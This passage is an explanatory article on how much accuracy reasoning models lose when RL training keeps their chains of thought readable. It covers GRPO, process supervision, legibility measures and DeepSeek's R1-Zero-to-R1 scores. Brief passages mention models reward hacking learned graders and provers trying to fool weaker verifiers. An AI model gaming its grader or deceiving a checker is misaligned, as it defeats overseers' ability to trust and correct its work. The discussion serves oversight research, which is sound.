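# How much accuracy readable reasoning costs in models trained by reinforcement learning

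## Outcome rewards, step supervision and what counts as readable reasoning

A large language model usually works through a hard problem by writing out intermediate steps, called its chain of thought, before it gives an answer. Developers improve such models with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many problems, a program or a person scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring attempts more likely. If the score depends only on the final answer, the model isn't rewarded for keeping its chain of thought readable. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which the Chinese company DeepSeek trained this way, sometimes mixed English and Chinese within one chain. Developers can make the reasoning more readable, but this may reduce accuracy. The size of that loss matters most for training methods in which somebody checks the reasoning step by step, because the checker has to be able to read the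 steps.

### How an outcome reward trains a chain of thought

Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, defined a chain of thought as a series of intermediate steps in natural language that lead to the final output. One of their examples is a school word problem that asks how many apples a cafeteria has if it starts with 23, uses 20 for lunch and buys 6 more. A model that answered at once gave 27. With a worked solution to a different problem in its prompt, the model wrote that 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9, and answered 9. Wei and colleagues obtained these steps by prompting alone. In today's reasoning models the chains are much longer and come mainly from reinforcement learning. Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) note in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* that this training optimizes the chains largely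 for the correctness of the final answer.

A reward of this kind is an outcome reward. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) writes it as a function that equals 1 if a verifier accepts the answer and 0 if it does not. The verifier can be very simple. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the company's account of R1-Zero and its successor, describes rules that compare the boxed answer to a mathematics problem with the known one, and a compiler that runs the model's code against test cases. DeepSeek also gave a format reward, weighted equally with the accuracy reward, for placing the reasoning between designated tags, but it did not reward the content of the reasoning. At this stage the company avoided learned reward models, which are neural networks trained to grade answers, because it had found that during large-scale training models tend to discover ways of scoring well with such a grader without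 doing the task. This failure is known as reward hacking.

To turn rewards into changes in the model, DeepSeek used Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a method that the company had introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). For each question the model samples a group of answers (16 in the R1-Zero run). Each answer i earns a reward r_i, and the method then computes the answer's advantage:

A_i = (r_i − mean) / std

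The mean and standard deviation are those of the group's rewards. A positive advantage raises the probability of the tokens (words or pieces of words) in that answer, and a negative one lowers it. GRPO uses the group average to estimate how good an answer ought to be. The older method, Proximal Policy Optimization, needs a second network of similar size to do this.

Suppose the model samples four answers to the apple problem.

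| Answer | Chain of thought | Final answer | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Plain English: 23 − 20 = 3, then 3 + 6 = 9 | 9 | 1 | +1 |
| B | The same steps, in a mix of English and Chinese | 9 | 1 | +1 |
| C | Plain English: 23 − 20 = 3, then 3 + 6 = 8 | 8 | 0 | −1 |
| D | Mixed languages, and it forgets the lunch: 23 + 6 = 29 | 29 | 0 | −1 |

The mean reward and the standard deviation are both 0.5, so each correct answer gets an advantage of +1 and each wrong one gets −1. Answer B is reinforced as much as answer A. Answer C, which any reader could easily follow and correct, is penalized as much as answer D. Every token in an answer also carries the same advantage, so the sound first step of answer C loses probability along with the slip that follows it. *VeriGate* (2026) notes that when all the answers in a group earn the same reward, every advantage is zero. The model would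 therefore learn nothing from a group of four correct answers, even if one were lucid and the other three close to gibberish.

A correctness-only reward doesn't penalise readable reasoning, and it spreads an unreadable habit only if the habit happens to go along with correct answers, whether because it helps or by luck. The full GRPO objective also penalises the model for moving away from a reference model, which pulls its text back towards the way it wrote before. This pull can be weak. When training R1-Zero, DeepSeek gave the penalty a weight of 0.001 and replaced the reference with the latest version of the model every 400 training steps, so the reference changed along with the text.

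### How step supervision differs

A model can reach a correct answer through bad reasoning. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) gives an example from a model trained on final answers. The problem was to find how many face masks a man uses every two days if he changes his mask twice every time he goes out and goes out three times a day. The model correctly found that he uses six masks a day. It then wrote that he "goes out 6 face masks every day" and that there are two days in a day, multiplied six by two, and answered 12. An outcome reward gives this solution full credit because the final answer is right.

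Step supervision, often called process supervision, scores the individual steps. In the textbook's notation, the reward is r_1 + r_2 + … + r_T, with one term for each of the T steps. *DeepSeekMath* gives a version for GRPO. A reward model scores every step, the method normalizes the scores across the group, and each token receives the sum of the normalized scores from its own step onwards. If a solution's three steps have normalized scores of 0.8, 0.6 and −1.5, tokens in the first step get 0.8 + 0.6 − 1.5 = −0.1, tokens in the second get 0.6 − 1.5 = −0.9, and tokens in the faulty third step get the largest penalty, −1.5.

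The step scores come from human labels. Uesato and colleagues showed annotators the problem, a reference solution and the model's solution, and asked them to mark the first major mistake, meaning a step that states something incorrect or that the model would have to undo to reach a correct solution. All steps before the mark counted as correct and the rest as incorrect. Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, had people label each step positive, negative or neutral, stopping at the first error. Their annotators saw the correct final answer but no reference solution, to avoid favouring one way of reaching the answer. Both groups used the labels to train a process reward model, a network that predicts the label of a new step and can grade far more text than people could.

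Lightman and colleagues argue that step labels make it easier to work out which part of a solution deserves credit or blame. Most attempts at hard problems contain an error somewhere, so knowing where the first error occurs is much more informative than knowing only that the attempt failed. But to label steps, people must understand the work. In Uesato and colleagues' example of chip design, a developer can optimize a layout by measuring its power consumption and area, but judging each design decision takes detailed expert knowledge. They add that step supervision favours steps that people understand, since people can approve those. Any training of this kind therefore includes an implicit readability constraint.

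One kind of step supervision does not require readable steps. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) lists three sources of step labels, which are human annotation, automated judging, and estimates from rollouts (fresh continuations sampled from a partial solution). Math-Shepherd, a rollout method, rates a step by whether continuations from it reach the correct final answer. No one has to read the step, and one in mixed English and Chinese scores as well as one in English if their continuations do equally well. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) describes such an estimate as "anchored to the final target". It locates errors more precisely than an outcome reward does, but it does not assess whether the reasoning is acceptable in itself. Automated judging falls somewhere in between, because the grading model has to make sense of the steps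 but may cope with a mixture of languages that most human annotators could not follow.

### Three properties that share the name "readable"

Roytburg and colleagues write that "prior work defines legibility inconsistently". This inconsistency matters for estimating how much accuracy models lose by making their reasoning readable, since studies of it measure at least three different things.

The easiest readability criterion to compute is whether the chain stays in one language. *DeepSeek-R1* describes a language-consistency reward equal to the fraction of words in the chain that are in the target language. DeepSeek added this directly to the rest of the reward. In the apple example, suppose the English chains score 1 for consistency and the mixed chains 0.6. The total rewards become 2 for the correct English answer, 1.6 for the correct mixed one, 1 for the wrong English one and 0.6 for the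 wrong mixed one. The advantages, in the same order, become roughly +1.30, +0.56, −0.56 and −1.30. The correct mixed answer is now reinforced less than half as strongly as the correct English one, and the wrong English answer is penalized less than half as strongly as the wrong mixed one. This is one way a readability constraint could reduce accuracy, because part of the training signal rewards language consistency instead of correctness.

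In *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025) have a language model grade legibility, meaning whether a person can follow the chain of thought, from 0 to 4. Confused or mistaken reasoning can still earn a 4 if a reader can follow it. However, the rubric also requires the chain to be in the language of the prompt, so clear reasoning in the wrong language scores 0. They defend this as a deliberately strict baseline because a monitor ought to flag an unexpected change of language. The legibility score therefore combines how easy the reasoning is to follow with whether it is in the expected language. A separate score, coverage, measures whether the chain contains all the reasoning a reader would need to reach the answer.

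The most demanding property is that a weaker checker can use the chain to tell right from wrong. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) call this checkability in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*. They define it by two conditions on a prover, which writes solutions, and a verifier, which judges them. Completeness requires the prover to produce correct solutions and the verifier to accept them. Soundness requires the verifier to reject every incorrect solution, including those from a prover of the same model class that tries to fool it. No real pair of models meets either condition perfectly, so in practice the researchers look for a verifier that accepts most correct solutions and is rarely fooled.

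A question in English about the hypotenuse of a right triangle with legs of 3 and 4 is enough to show how the three differ. The first three chains below are examples from the rubric of Emmons and colleagues, and the fourth is adapted from another example in it.

| Chain of thought | In the question's language? | Can a person follow it? | Can a weaker checker judge the answer from it? |
|---|---|---|---|
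| A full derivation from the Pythagorean theorem, in German | No | Yes, with German | Yes, with German |
| Clouds shaped like 3² + 4², 9 + 16 and 25, then a bird that sings about the number 5 | Yes | Only in part | Hardly |
| "I must compute √25 = 5" | Yes | Yes | No, since the origin of 25 is missing |
| "By Newton's law of triangles, take the cube root of 3² + 4², which is 2.92" | Yes | Yes | Perhaps not, since a fluent appeal to an invented law may fool it |

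The last column is only an illustration, because soundness is a property of a verifier across a range of solutions and no single chain can establish it. The √25 chain is a simplified version of a problem that Roytburg and colleagues raise about strong models, whose reasoning can be locally coherent and still skip steps that only another strong model could fill in.

A person who labels steps needs to follow them and spot their errors. Keeping the reasoning in one language helps only to the extent that the labeller doesn't know the other language, and it does nothing about missing steps. A measured loss of accuracy from language consistency is therefore at best indirect evidence of how much accuracy step supervision loses, and a measured loss from checkability is more direct evidence. None of the three properties guarantees faithfulness, which means that the written chain matches the computation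 inside the network. Uesato and colleagues warn that a written trace need not represent the model's internal reasoning.

### Two ways to state the cost

The plainest measure is the number of percentage points of benchmark accuracy that a constraint takes away:

points lost = A_free − A_constrained

Here A_free is accuracy after training without the constraint and A_constrained is accuracy with it. Jan Leike's essay *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* calls such a loss a performance tax, and Kirchner and colleagues call it a legibility tax when the constraint is legibility. The tax is negative if the constrained model does better. Leike prefers to express it as the extra computing power the constrained model needs at inference to match the unconstrained one. For example, the tax is 100% if the model must always generate two answers and keep the better one. This percentage converts directly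 into money, but calculating it requires accuracy measurements at several levels of computing power, not just a single benchmark score.

Points lost ignore how much there was to lose. The other measure compares the loss with what training had achieved:

share of gain lost = (A_free − A_constrained) / (A_free − A_start)

A_start is the same model's accuracy on the same benchmark before the training in question. The share of gain lost is closely related to the "performance gap recovered" that Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) defined in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, a study of strong models that learn from weaker supervisors. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) expresses performance gap recovered as the improvement over a floor, divided by the distance from the floor to a ceiling. With A_start as the floor and A_free as the ceiling, the share of gain lost is one minus that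 ratio.

Suppose a model starts at 70% accuracy and reaches 74% with unconstrained training but 72% with a readability constraint. The constraint lowers accuracy by 2 points, which is half of the 4 points that unconstrained training added. If the model had started at 14%, the same 2 points would be about 3% of the gain. When gains are small, the share of the gain lost is also much more sensitive to error than the number of points lost. A one-point error in the constrained score would change the share from 50% to 25% or 75% in the first case, and from about 3% to about 2% or 5% in the second.

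How much accuracy a developer can give up for readable reasoning depends on how the model will be used. Leike argues that in a competitive market even a 10% performance tax might be prohibitive, because customers can move to a rival, whereas AI systems doing alignment research could bear a far larger one. A developer choosing between outcome rewards and step supervision therefore needs to know how much readability changes accuracy, and arguments from principle don't settle whether it raises or lowers it. *DeepSeek-R1* left the reasoning unconstrained on the hypothesis that human patterns of reasoning may limit what a model can discover. Lightman and colleagues point out that step supervision shows where errors occur, which could improve accuracy. Both effects could be present at once. If keeping the steps readable lowered accuracy by 3 points and the more precise feedback raised it by 4,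 a comparison of the two finished models would show only the net gain of 1 point.

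## What DeepSeek recorded between R1-Zero and R1

DeepSeek first trained a large model, R1-Zero, without regard for how readable its reasoning was. It then trained a readable model, R1, from the same base. *DeepSeek-R1* reports benchmark scores for both and for three models in between. Most scores fell when DeepSeek added readable examples to the training, then recovered, fully on some tests and only partly on others. These scores are valuable because the models have 671 billion parameters, far more than most research groups can train. But DeepSeek was building a product and did not design the sequence as an experiment on readability.

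### R1-Zero's training and its text

R1-Zero started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a general text-prediction model. Developers normally put such a model through supervised fine-tuning, which teaches it to imitate worked examples, before reinforcement learning, but DeepSeek skipped that step. Its prompt template asked for the tagged format and did not tell the model to reflect or use a particular strategy, because the company wanted to see what the rule-based rewards for accuracy and format would produce by themselves.

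During training, R1-Zero's average accuracy on AIME 2024, the 2024 problems of a mathematics competition for American high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its chains of thought grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands. Words such as "mistake", "however" and "check" became five to seven times as frequent, and "wait", which hardly occurred early in training, spiked after step 8,000. DeepSeek had not directly rewarded longer reasoning or the use of these words.

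R1-Zero's responses were often unsuitable for readers. They mixed languages, lacked formatting to highlight the answer, and ended with a summary that contained only the answer. DeepSeek attributes the mixing to the base model's training data, which covers several languages but is mostly in English and Chinese. A model fluent in both will sometimes continue an English chain of thought in Chinese. That explains the mixing but not whether it helped R1-Zero solve problems. DeepSeek published no rate of mixing for R1-Zero, and a later outside count found less mixing in R1-Zero than in R1, so the evidence for mixing in R1-Zero is mainly DeepSeek's own description.

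### The four stages that followed

DeepSeek built R1 in four stages and named the intermediate models Dev1, Dev2 and Dev3.

| Model | Starting point | Training | Pressure towards readable reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | V3-Base | Reinforcement learning | None beyond the tags |
| Dev1 | V3-Base | Fine-tuning on thousands of "cold-start" examples | Chains rewritten in one language and a conversational style |
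| Dev2 | Dev1 | Reinforcement learning | Language-consistency reward |
| Dev3 | V3-Base | Fine-tuning on about 800,000 examples | Filter against mixed languages, long paragraphs and code blocks |
| R1 | Dev3 | Reinforcement learning on reasoning problems and general requests | Rewards for human preferences, though the one for helpfulness covers only the final summary |

The cold-start examples gave reinforcement learning a more orderly starting point than the raw base model. DeepSeek's motive was mainly commercial, since users find a chain easier to follow when it resembles a person thinking aloud. The company collected thousands of reasoning problems and sampled several R1-Zero solutions to each. It kept those with a correct final answer and a readable format, and used rules to catch repetition and mixed languages. DeepSeek-V3, the company's ordinary chat model, then polished the reasoning,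 translated it into the question's language where necessary, and wrote a summary. Human annotators set the style by rewriting some chains to sound natural and conversational. A language model then rewrote more chains in the same style, and people checked the results.

The rewriting also changed the style of the reasoning. DeepSeek preferred first-person chains of thought that begin by making sense of the problem, then reflect and verify. R1 often writes "I", whereas R1-Zero tended to write "we" or avoid pronouns. The company warns that this style reflects its own engineering and may lead users to trust it more than they should. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (Marjanović, Patel et al., 2025) similarly suggests that R1's human-like reasoning may owe much to curated data, and that the model did not necessarily rediscover it through reinforcement learning. The paper also notes that the exact contents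 of the cold-start set are unknown.

DeepSeek produced Dev2 by training Dev1 with reinforcement learning on mathematics, coding, science and logic, using the same method as for R1-Zero but adding the language-consistency reward. It continued until performance on reasoning tasks levelled off. DeepSeek then sampled several responses to each problem from Dev2, kept only the correct ones, and discarded those with chains of thought that were chaotic or hard to read. This produced about 600,000 reasoning examples, and DeepSeek added about 200,000 more on writing, factual questions and other general tasks.

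DeepSeek made Dev3 by fine-tuning the base model on this larger collection, rather than continuing from Dev2, as Marjanović and colleagues point out. In the last stage, which produced R1, DeepSeek combined rule-based rewards for reasoning with learned reward models for helpfulness and harmlessness. It had tried process reward models but set them aside, and it used no step supervision at any stage.

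### The scores from stage to stage

The pattern appears on four benchmarks: AIME; CNMO 2024, a Chinese high-school mathematics olympiad; GPQA Diamond, graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry; and LiveCodeBench, competitive programming problems. Scores are percentages, and the last two columns give differences in percentage points.

| Benchmark | R1-Zero | Dev1 | Dev2 | Dev3 | R1 | R1-Zero to Dev1 | R1-Zero to R1 |
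|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 77.9 | 59.0 | 74.0 | 78.1 | 79.8 | −18.9 | +1.9 |
| CNMO 2024 | 88.1 | 58.0 | 73.9 | 77.3 | 78.8 | −30.1 | −9.3 |
| GPQA Diamond | 75.8 | 66.1 | 70.7 | 71.2 | 71.5 | −9.7 | −4.3 |
| LiveCodeBench | 50.0 | 57.5 | 63.5 | 64.6 | 65.9 | +7.5 | +15.9 |

The steep fall in DeepSeek's stage scores comes at Dev1, before the language-consistency reward was introduced, although discussions of R1 tend to associate the loss of accuracy from making reasoning readable with that reward. Soon after the release, for example, Mercer, Spillard and Martin (2025) wrote in *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* that performance decreased when DeepSeek began to encourage language consistency. All four scores rise by between 4.6 and 15.9 points at Dev2, the first model trained with the reward. This doesn't show that the reward was harmless,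 because the same stage added a full round of reinforcement learning, and a gain of 15 points could easily mask a loss of a few. DeepSeek did find a slight loss in a separate ablation that compared two runs, one with the reward and one without.

Mercer and colleagues also asked whether a model could reason without constraint, in any language, and have its chain of thought translated afterwards. DeepSeek did something similar when it translated R1-Zero's chains for the cold-start set, but it used the translations as training data and did not test them as a substitute for readable reasoning.

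The AIME score recovers fully by Dev3, while CNMO regains about two-thirds of what it lost and GPQA a little over half. From Dev1 onwards, the AIME and CNMO scores are nearly equal. AIME goes from 59.0 at Dev1 to 74.0 at Dev2, 78.1 at Dev3 and 79.8 at R1, and CNMO goes from 58.0 to 73.9, 77.3 and 78.8, so both gain 20.8 points. They differ in how fully they recover because R1-Zero scored 77.9 on AIME but 88.1 on CNMO. The evidence that readable training does lasting damage to competition mathematics therefore depends heavily on R1-Zero's unusually high CNMO score.

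Competitive programming improved at every stage. On the hardest LiveCodeBench problems, accuracy rose from 17.1% for R1-Zero to 23.2% for Dev1, and then to 30.4%, 33.2% and 34.4% over the next three stages. The early improvement looks like a real gain in solving problems, perhaps because DeepSeek gathered thousands of competitive programming problems while preparing the cold-start data. Better formatting could also have raised the score, because the benchmark extracts programs only from marked blocks of code, but R1-Zero solved 98.1% of the easy problems, so the extraction must usually have worked.

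Scores on two other coding benchmarks, SWE-bench Verified and Aider, which test work on realistic software projects, fell at Dev1 before they rose. R1 finished ahead of R1-Zero on both, with 49.2% against 43.2% on SWE-bench Verified and 53.3% against 12.2% on Aider. On a test of following explicit instructions, R1 scored 83.3% and R1-Zero scored 46.6%. A developer choosing R1 over R1-Zero would give up some accuracy on science questions, and perhaps on olympiad mathematics, for large improvements on other tasks.

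The apparent cost also depends on the edition of the paper. In January 2025 DeepSeek reported that R1-Zero scored 71.0% on AIME, 8.8 points below R1. The later version puts the score at 77.9%, only 1.9 points below R1, and Nature Asia repeated that figure in its press notice for the peer-reviewed paper. R1-Zero's GPQA score also rose, from 73.3% to 75.8%, which widened its lead over R1 from 1.8 points to 4.3. R1's scores on these tests did not change, nor did R1-Zero's 50.0% on LiveCodeBench. The revisions of 6.9 and 2.5 points are as large as many of the readability costs one might hope to measure.

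### How much the small tests can show

AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so each is worth 3.3 points, and R1's 1.9-point lead over R1-Zero amounts to less than one problem. DeepSeek sampled 64 answers to every problem, which reduces the noise from individual attempts but not from the choice of problems. If the 30 problems are a random draw from similar ones, the standard error of a score near 78% could be as high as 7.6 points. The difference between two models is less noisy, since both tend to fail on the same problems. The 18.9-point fall at Dev1, worth almost six problems, is hard to dismiss as chance, but R1's final lead over R1-Zero could easily be chance.

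DeepSeek does not state how many problems its CNMO set contains, but nearly all the CNMO scores it published, for its own models and for competitors', match multiples of 1/176 after rounding. This pattern would result from 11 problems with 16 attempts each, 22 with 8, or 44 with 4. If the set is one of those sizes, R1-Zero's 9.3-point lead over R1 is equivalent to about one to four problems. The lead may be real, but it is weak evidence for any general estimate of how much accuracy models lose when they are trained to reason readably.

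GPQA Diamond has 198 questions, more than CNMO, and R1-Zero's lead over R1 is equivalent to eight or nine of them. DeepSeek marks R1-Zero's score of 75.8% as statistically significant by a t-test at p < 0.01. If the test treats repeated samples as its units, the lead is unlikely to come from chance variation in the models' answers, but it could depend on which questions were chosen. GPQA is still better evidence than CNMO that R1-Zero kept an advantage over R1 on some tasks.

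AIME is also weaker evidence of full recovery because DeepSeek used it as the main validation set early in development, when it was choosing which base models to train. Making decisions while watching one benchmark tends to produce a method that does well on that benchmark. This wouldn't affect every later stage equally, and we can't tell from the scores how much it mattered.

### What changed besides readability

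R1-Zero is the base model after a very long reinforcement-learning run. Dev1 is the same base model after fine-tuning on a few thousand readable examples, the cold-start set, with no reinforcement learning of its own. The table therefore doesn't show a single model losing accuracy and then regaining it. The base model scored 15.6% on AIME at the start of R1-Zero's training, and fine-tuning on the cold-start set evidently took it most of the way to R1-Zero's level, a large gain for so few examples.

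The formula for the share of gain lost has the same problem. Unconstrained training added 62.3 points on AIME, and Dev1 scores 18.9 points below R1-Zero, so the formula gives 30%. But the formula is meant to compare constrained and unconstrained versions of the same training, and here the training methods differ altogether. Applied to the finished R1, it gives −3%, but that comparison is skewed in the opposite direction because R1 went through two rounds of fine-tuning data and two of reinforcement learning that R1-Zero never had.

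DeepSeek attributes Dev1's weaker reasoning to the small size of the cold-start set. Dev3 is the best check on this explanation because it shares Dev1's base model and training method. Both learned from readable chains, and DeepSeek again filtered out mixed languages for Dev3. Yet Dev3 scored 78.1% on AIME, 19.1 points above Dev1 and level with R1-Zero, so training on readable examples cannot by itself explain Dev1's lower score. The comparison fits DeepSeek's explanation but doesn't isolate size, since Dev3's examples also came from a different model, which had already learned to reason in a readable style through reinforcement learning.

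The mix of subjects in the fine-tuning data may matter too. Of the roughly 805,000 examples behind Dev3, about 395,000 concern mathematics and 211,000 concern code, but only 10,124 (about 1.3%) concern science and engineering. Scores on GPQA, which tests science, barely changed after Dev2. R1 may never have caught up with R1-Zero on GPQA because the data contained so little science, and not because its reasoning was made readable. Nobody has tested this by adding science examples in the same style.

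R1-Zero also trained for longer, using about 101,000 GPU hours, against 41,000 for R1 and another 5,000 to create R1's fine-tuning data. DeepSeek allowed R1-Zero's chains to run up to 65,536 tokens during training, but capped R1's at 32,768 in its first round of reinforcement learning. Either difference could have given R1-Zero an edge on the hardest problems. On the other hand, some of the computing power used to train R1-Zero also benefited R1, because R1-Zero's solutions supplied R1's cold-start data.

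DeepSeek reported accuracy at each stage but no matching score for language mixing, legibility or checkability. The 18.9-point drop may have come with a large improvement in readability or a modest one, and the later recovery may have involved some return to less readable text. Nature Asia mentions that the finished R1 still mixes languages occasionally. Without readability scores for the same five models, the table could not be used to calculate the accuracy lost per unit of readability gained, even if everything else had stayed constant.

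### Whether human examples cap performance

DeepSeek had a theoretical reason for training R1-Zero without first showing it human demonstrations. A model that starts from demonstrations tends to reproduce human ways of reasoning, and reinforcement learning can reinforce only what the model tries. If the best route to an answer is one people would not write down, early imitation may make the model less likely to sample it. The company still held this view when it described the cold-start data, acknowledging that R1-Zero's raw chains may have potential beyond "the limitations of current human priors".

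In the January 2025 version, by contrast, DeepSeek wrote that cold-start data designed with human priors led to better performance than R1-Zero's. The two statements are compatible, since human guidance could help a model during one training run and still limit what it might eventually discover. But they lead to different predictions about a comparison like this one, and the table gives some support to each. R1-Zero's higher scores on CNMO and GPQA fit the idea that human guidance caps performance. R1's much higher LiveCodeBench score and Dev3's recovery on AIME are evidence against a cap that applies across tasks.

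The comparison is also a weak test of the idea, because the cold-start set does not consist of human solutions. Most of what is known about it suggests that it contains R1-Zero's own successful reasoning, reworded by people and language models. Rewording could preserve any strategy R1-Zero had discovered, as long as it can be expressed in ordinary language. It would remove a method that works only in an unreadable form, but DeepSeek gives no example of one. A proper test would train one model on human-written solutions and another on reworded machine solutions of equal number and difficulty, then give both the same reinforcement learning.

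Human reasoning also influenced R1-Zero, because its base model had learned from an enormous body of human text. Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models* reports that DeepSeek acknowledges this text may have included outputs from OpenAI's or other companies' models. In the same article, the computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati explains that if the correct answer is already among the base model's 15 or so most likely answers, reinforcement learning can improve the score by moving it to the top. By this account, R1-Zero may have become better at selecting familiar reasoning without finding much that was new.

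DeepSeek ran a smaller experiment to try to rule out the possibility that its model had learned to reason from another reasoning model's output. It applied reinforcement learning to Qwen2-Math-7B, which Alibaba had released in August 2024, before the first public reasoning model. The trained model scored 22.3% on AIME 2024, compared with 7.9% for Alibaba's own instruction-tuned version. Reinforcement learning can evidently improve mathematical reasoning without exposure to another reasoning model's chains. The experiment does little to rule out the influence of human reasoning patterns, which any model trained on mathematical text will have absorbed.

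A comparison using Qwen2.5-32B, a mid-sized model with 32 billion parameters, is more direct evidence against the idea that readable examples impose a low ceiling on accuracy. DeepSeek trained the base model with reinforcement learning alone for more than 10,000 steps, and separately fine-tuned the same base on the 800,000 examples prepared for Dev3. The first model scored 47.0% on AIME, 55.0% on GPQA and 40.2% on LiveCodeBench. The second, which had no reinforcement learning, scored 72.6%, 62.1% and 57.2%. However, the filtered, readable chains it learned from came from a far stronger teacher, and DeepSeek had no such teacher for its largest model. If human patterns do limit discovery, the limit would matter most for a model that has no stronger teacher. R1-Zero's leads on CNMO and GPQA suggest such a limit but don't establish it, because differences in data, computing power and chain length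 could also explain them.

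## Training runs with and without a language reward

R1-Zero and R1 differ in too many ways for a comparison of their scores to show how much accuracy is lost by making reasoning readable. A cleaner experiment is to train two copies of one model on the same problems and reward only one copy for keeping its chain of thought in a single language. DeepSeek ran such an experiment, and other groups have since run more on small open models. The accuracy losses range from almost nothing to 18 points, and the largest were in models that had to reason in a language they handle badly.

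### When a language reward changes what a model learns

If the language-consistency reward carries a weight w, the total becomes

total reward = accuracy reward + w × (target-language words / all words)

DeepSeek's w was 1.

Suppose a model that reasons freely solves 80% of its training problems and writes 90% of its words in the target language. If it uses only that language, it solves 76%. With a weight of w on the language reward, free reasoning earns 0.80 + 0.90w on average, and consistent reasoning earns 0.76 + w. Consistency lowers accuracy by 0.04 and raises the language share by 0.10, so it earns a higher reward when w exceeds 0.04/0.10 = 0.4. At a weight of 0.2, free reasoning earns more, 0.98 against 0.96. At DeepSeek's weight of 1, consistent reasoning earns 1.76 against 1.70, so training favors it even though it is less accurate.

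By the same arithmetic, losing accuracy raises the total reward only if the loss is smaller than w times the improvement in language share. If 98% of a model's words are already in the target language and w is 1, a loss of more than 2 points can't raise the total reward. If the model has switched completely to another language, almost any loss could raise it. A language reward could therefore reduce accuracy much more in a model that has left the target language than in one that uses an occasional foreign word.

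These averages do not account for how GRPO computes advantages. An accuracy reward alone gives no training signal when every answer in a group is correct, because every advantage is then zero. With a language reward added, the advantages in such a group depend only on language share. Four correct answers with shares of 1, 1, 0.9 and 0.7 get advantages of +0.82, +0.82, 0 and −1.63. These are the same for any positive weight w, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels it. On problems the model always solves, a weight far below the break-even of 0.4 therefore pushes towards consistency as strongly as a larger one.

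Groups in which every answer is correct become more common as a model improves. If it solves a problem 80% of the time, all 16 sampled answers are correct in about 3% of groups. At 95%, this rises to about 44%. In groups where every answer is wrong, the language reward likewise reinforces answers for being in the right language, even though they are wrong.

### DeepSeek's comparison

DeepSeek tested the language reward on R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model it had fine-tuned on the 800,000 examples prepared for Dev3. Language consistency declined gradually during reinforcement learning without the reward but stayed stable with it. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that the model trained with the reward performed comparably to the one trained without it on the mathematics benchmark and slightly worse on the coding benchmark.

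DeepSeek plots these results in a figure but gives no numbers in the text. The supplement to the peer-reviewed version, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Nature, 2025), also presents the experiment in a figure, and none of its 29 tables covers it. Without exact numbers, the "slight" drop in accuracy could be half a point or three points.

This comparison is still better evidence about the language reward than the scores of Dev1 and Dev2, since the two runs share a starting model and a training method. But the distilled model had learned from chains that DeepSeek had already filtered to remove mixed languages, so the reward only had to preserve a readable style. Making R1-Zero's chains consistent after thousands of steps of unconstrained training might have lowered accuracy more.

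### How an accuracy reward selects a language

Language consistency declines even when nobody rewards a change of language. Park, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *When Verifiable Rewards Switch the Language*, traced this decline to the answers that GRPO samples. They trained small models on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, translated into Chinese, Japanese, Korean, Thai and Ukrainian. For a Korean question about the combined age of two brothers, the model sampled one solution in Korean and another in English. Both reached 32 and earned full reward.

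English becomes more common during training because English chains are correct more often. Suppose a model samples eight answers to a Korean question, six in Korean and two in English, and two of the Korean answers and both English ones are correct. Since half the group is correct, each correct answer gets an advantage of +1, whatever its language, and each wrong one gets −1. The English answers average +1 and the Korean answers average −0.33. Training therefore raises the probability of English, and the next group contains more English answers, which reinforces the shift.

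In the clearest case, Park and colleagues trained Meta's Llama-3.2-3B on the Ukrainian problems. Between roughly steps 100 and 250, its chains of thought switched from Ukrainian to English and its accuracy rose sharply. It answered a sample problem wrongly in Ukrainian at step 100 and correctly in English at step 200.

The table gives eight of the paper's 15 runs. The starting values are calculated from the final scores and changes the paper reports. All figures are percentages on the translated GSM8K test.

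| Model | Question language | Accuracy before → after | Words in question's language before → after | English words before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2 1B | Ukrainian | 7.4 → 45.2 | 75.8 → 0.3 | 6.0 |
| OLMo-2 1B | Korean | 6.6 → 46.5 | 93.7 → 14.3 | 5.2 |
| Llama-3.2 3B | Ukrainian | 53.8 → 70.9 | 82.9 → 0.3 | 16.0 |
| Llama-3.2 3B | Korean | 46.8 → 61.3 | 90.5 → 82.4 | 7.6 |
| Llama-3.2 3B | Thai | 58.3 → 74.6 | 94.2 → 84.1 | 6.1 |
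| Qwen-2.5 1.5B | Ukrainian | 34.8 → 39.7 | 98.8 → 99.3 | 0.7 |
| Qwen-2.5 1.5B | Korean | 38.7 → 42.2 | 96.7 → 94.3 | 1.2 |
| Qwen-2.5 1.5B | Thai | 36.6 → 68.3 | 87.2 → 8.3 | 9.4 |

OLMo-2, which was trained mostly on English text, switched to English in all five languages. Llama switched only in Ukrainian and Qwen only in Thai. Park and colleagues explain the pattern mainly by the amount of training data in each language, which was smallest for Thai and Ukrainian. That can't be the whole explanation, since Llama stayed in Thai and Qwen stayed in Ukrainian.

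The language each model dropped fits better with how much English the model used before training (the last column) than with the accuracy gap between languages. Before training, Llama scored about 80% on the English problems, 26 points above its Ukrainian score and 33 above its Korean score, yet it dropped Ukrainian. Of the five languages, Llama used the most English in Ukrainian before training, and Qwen used the most in Thai. If a model rarely writes in English, reinforcement learning has little English to strengthen. This is a pattern in only two models, and Qwen's starting share of English in Chinese (7.9%) was not far below its share in Thai.

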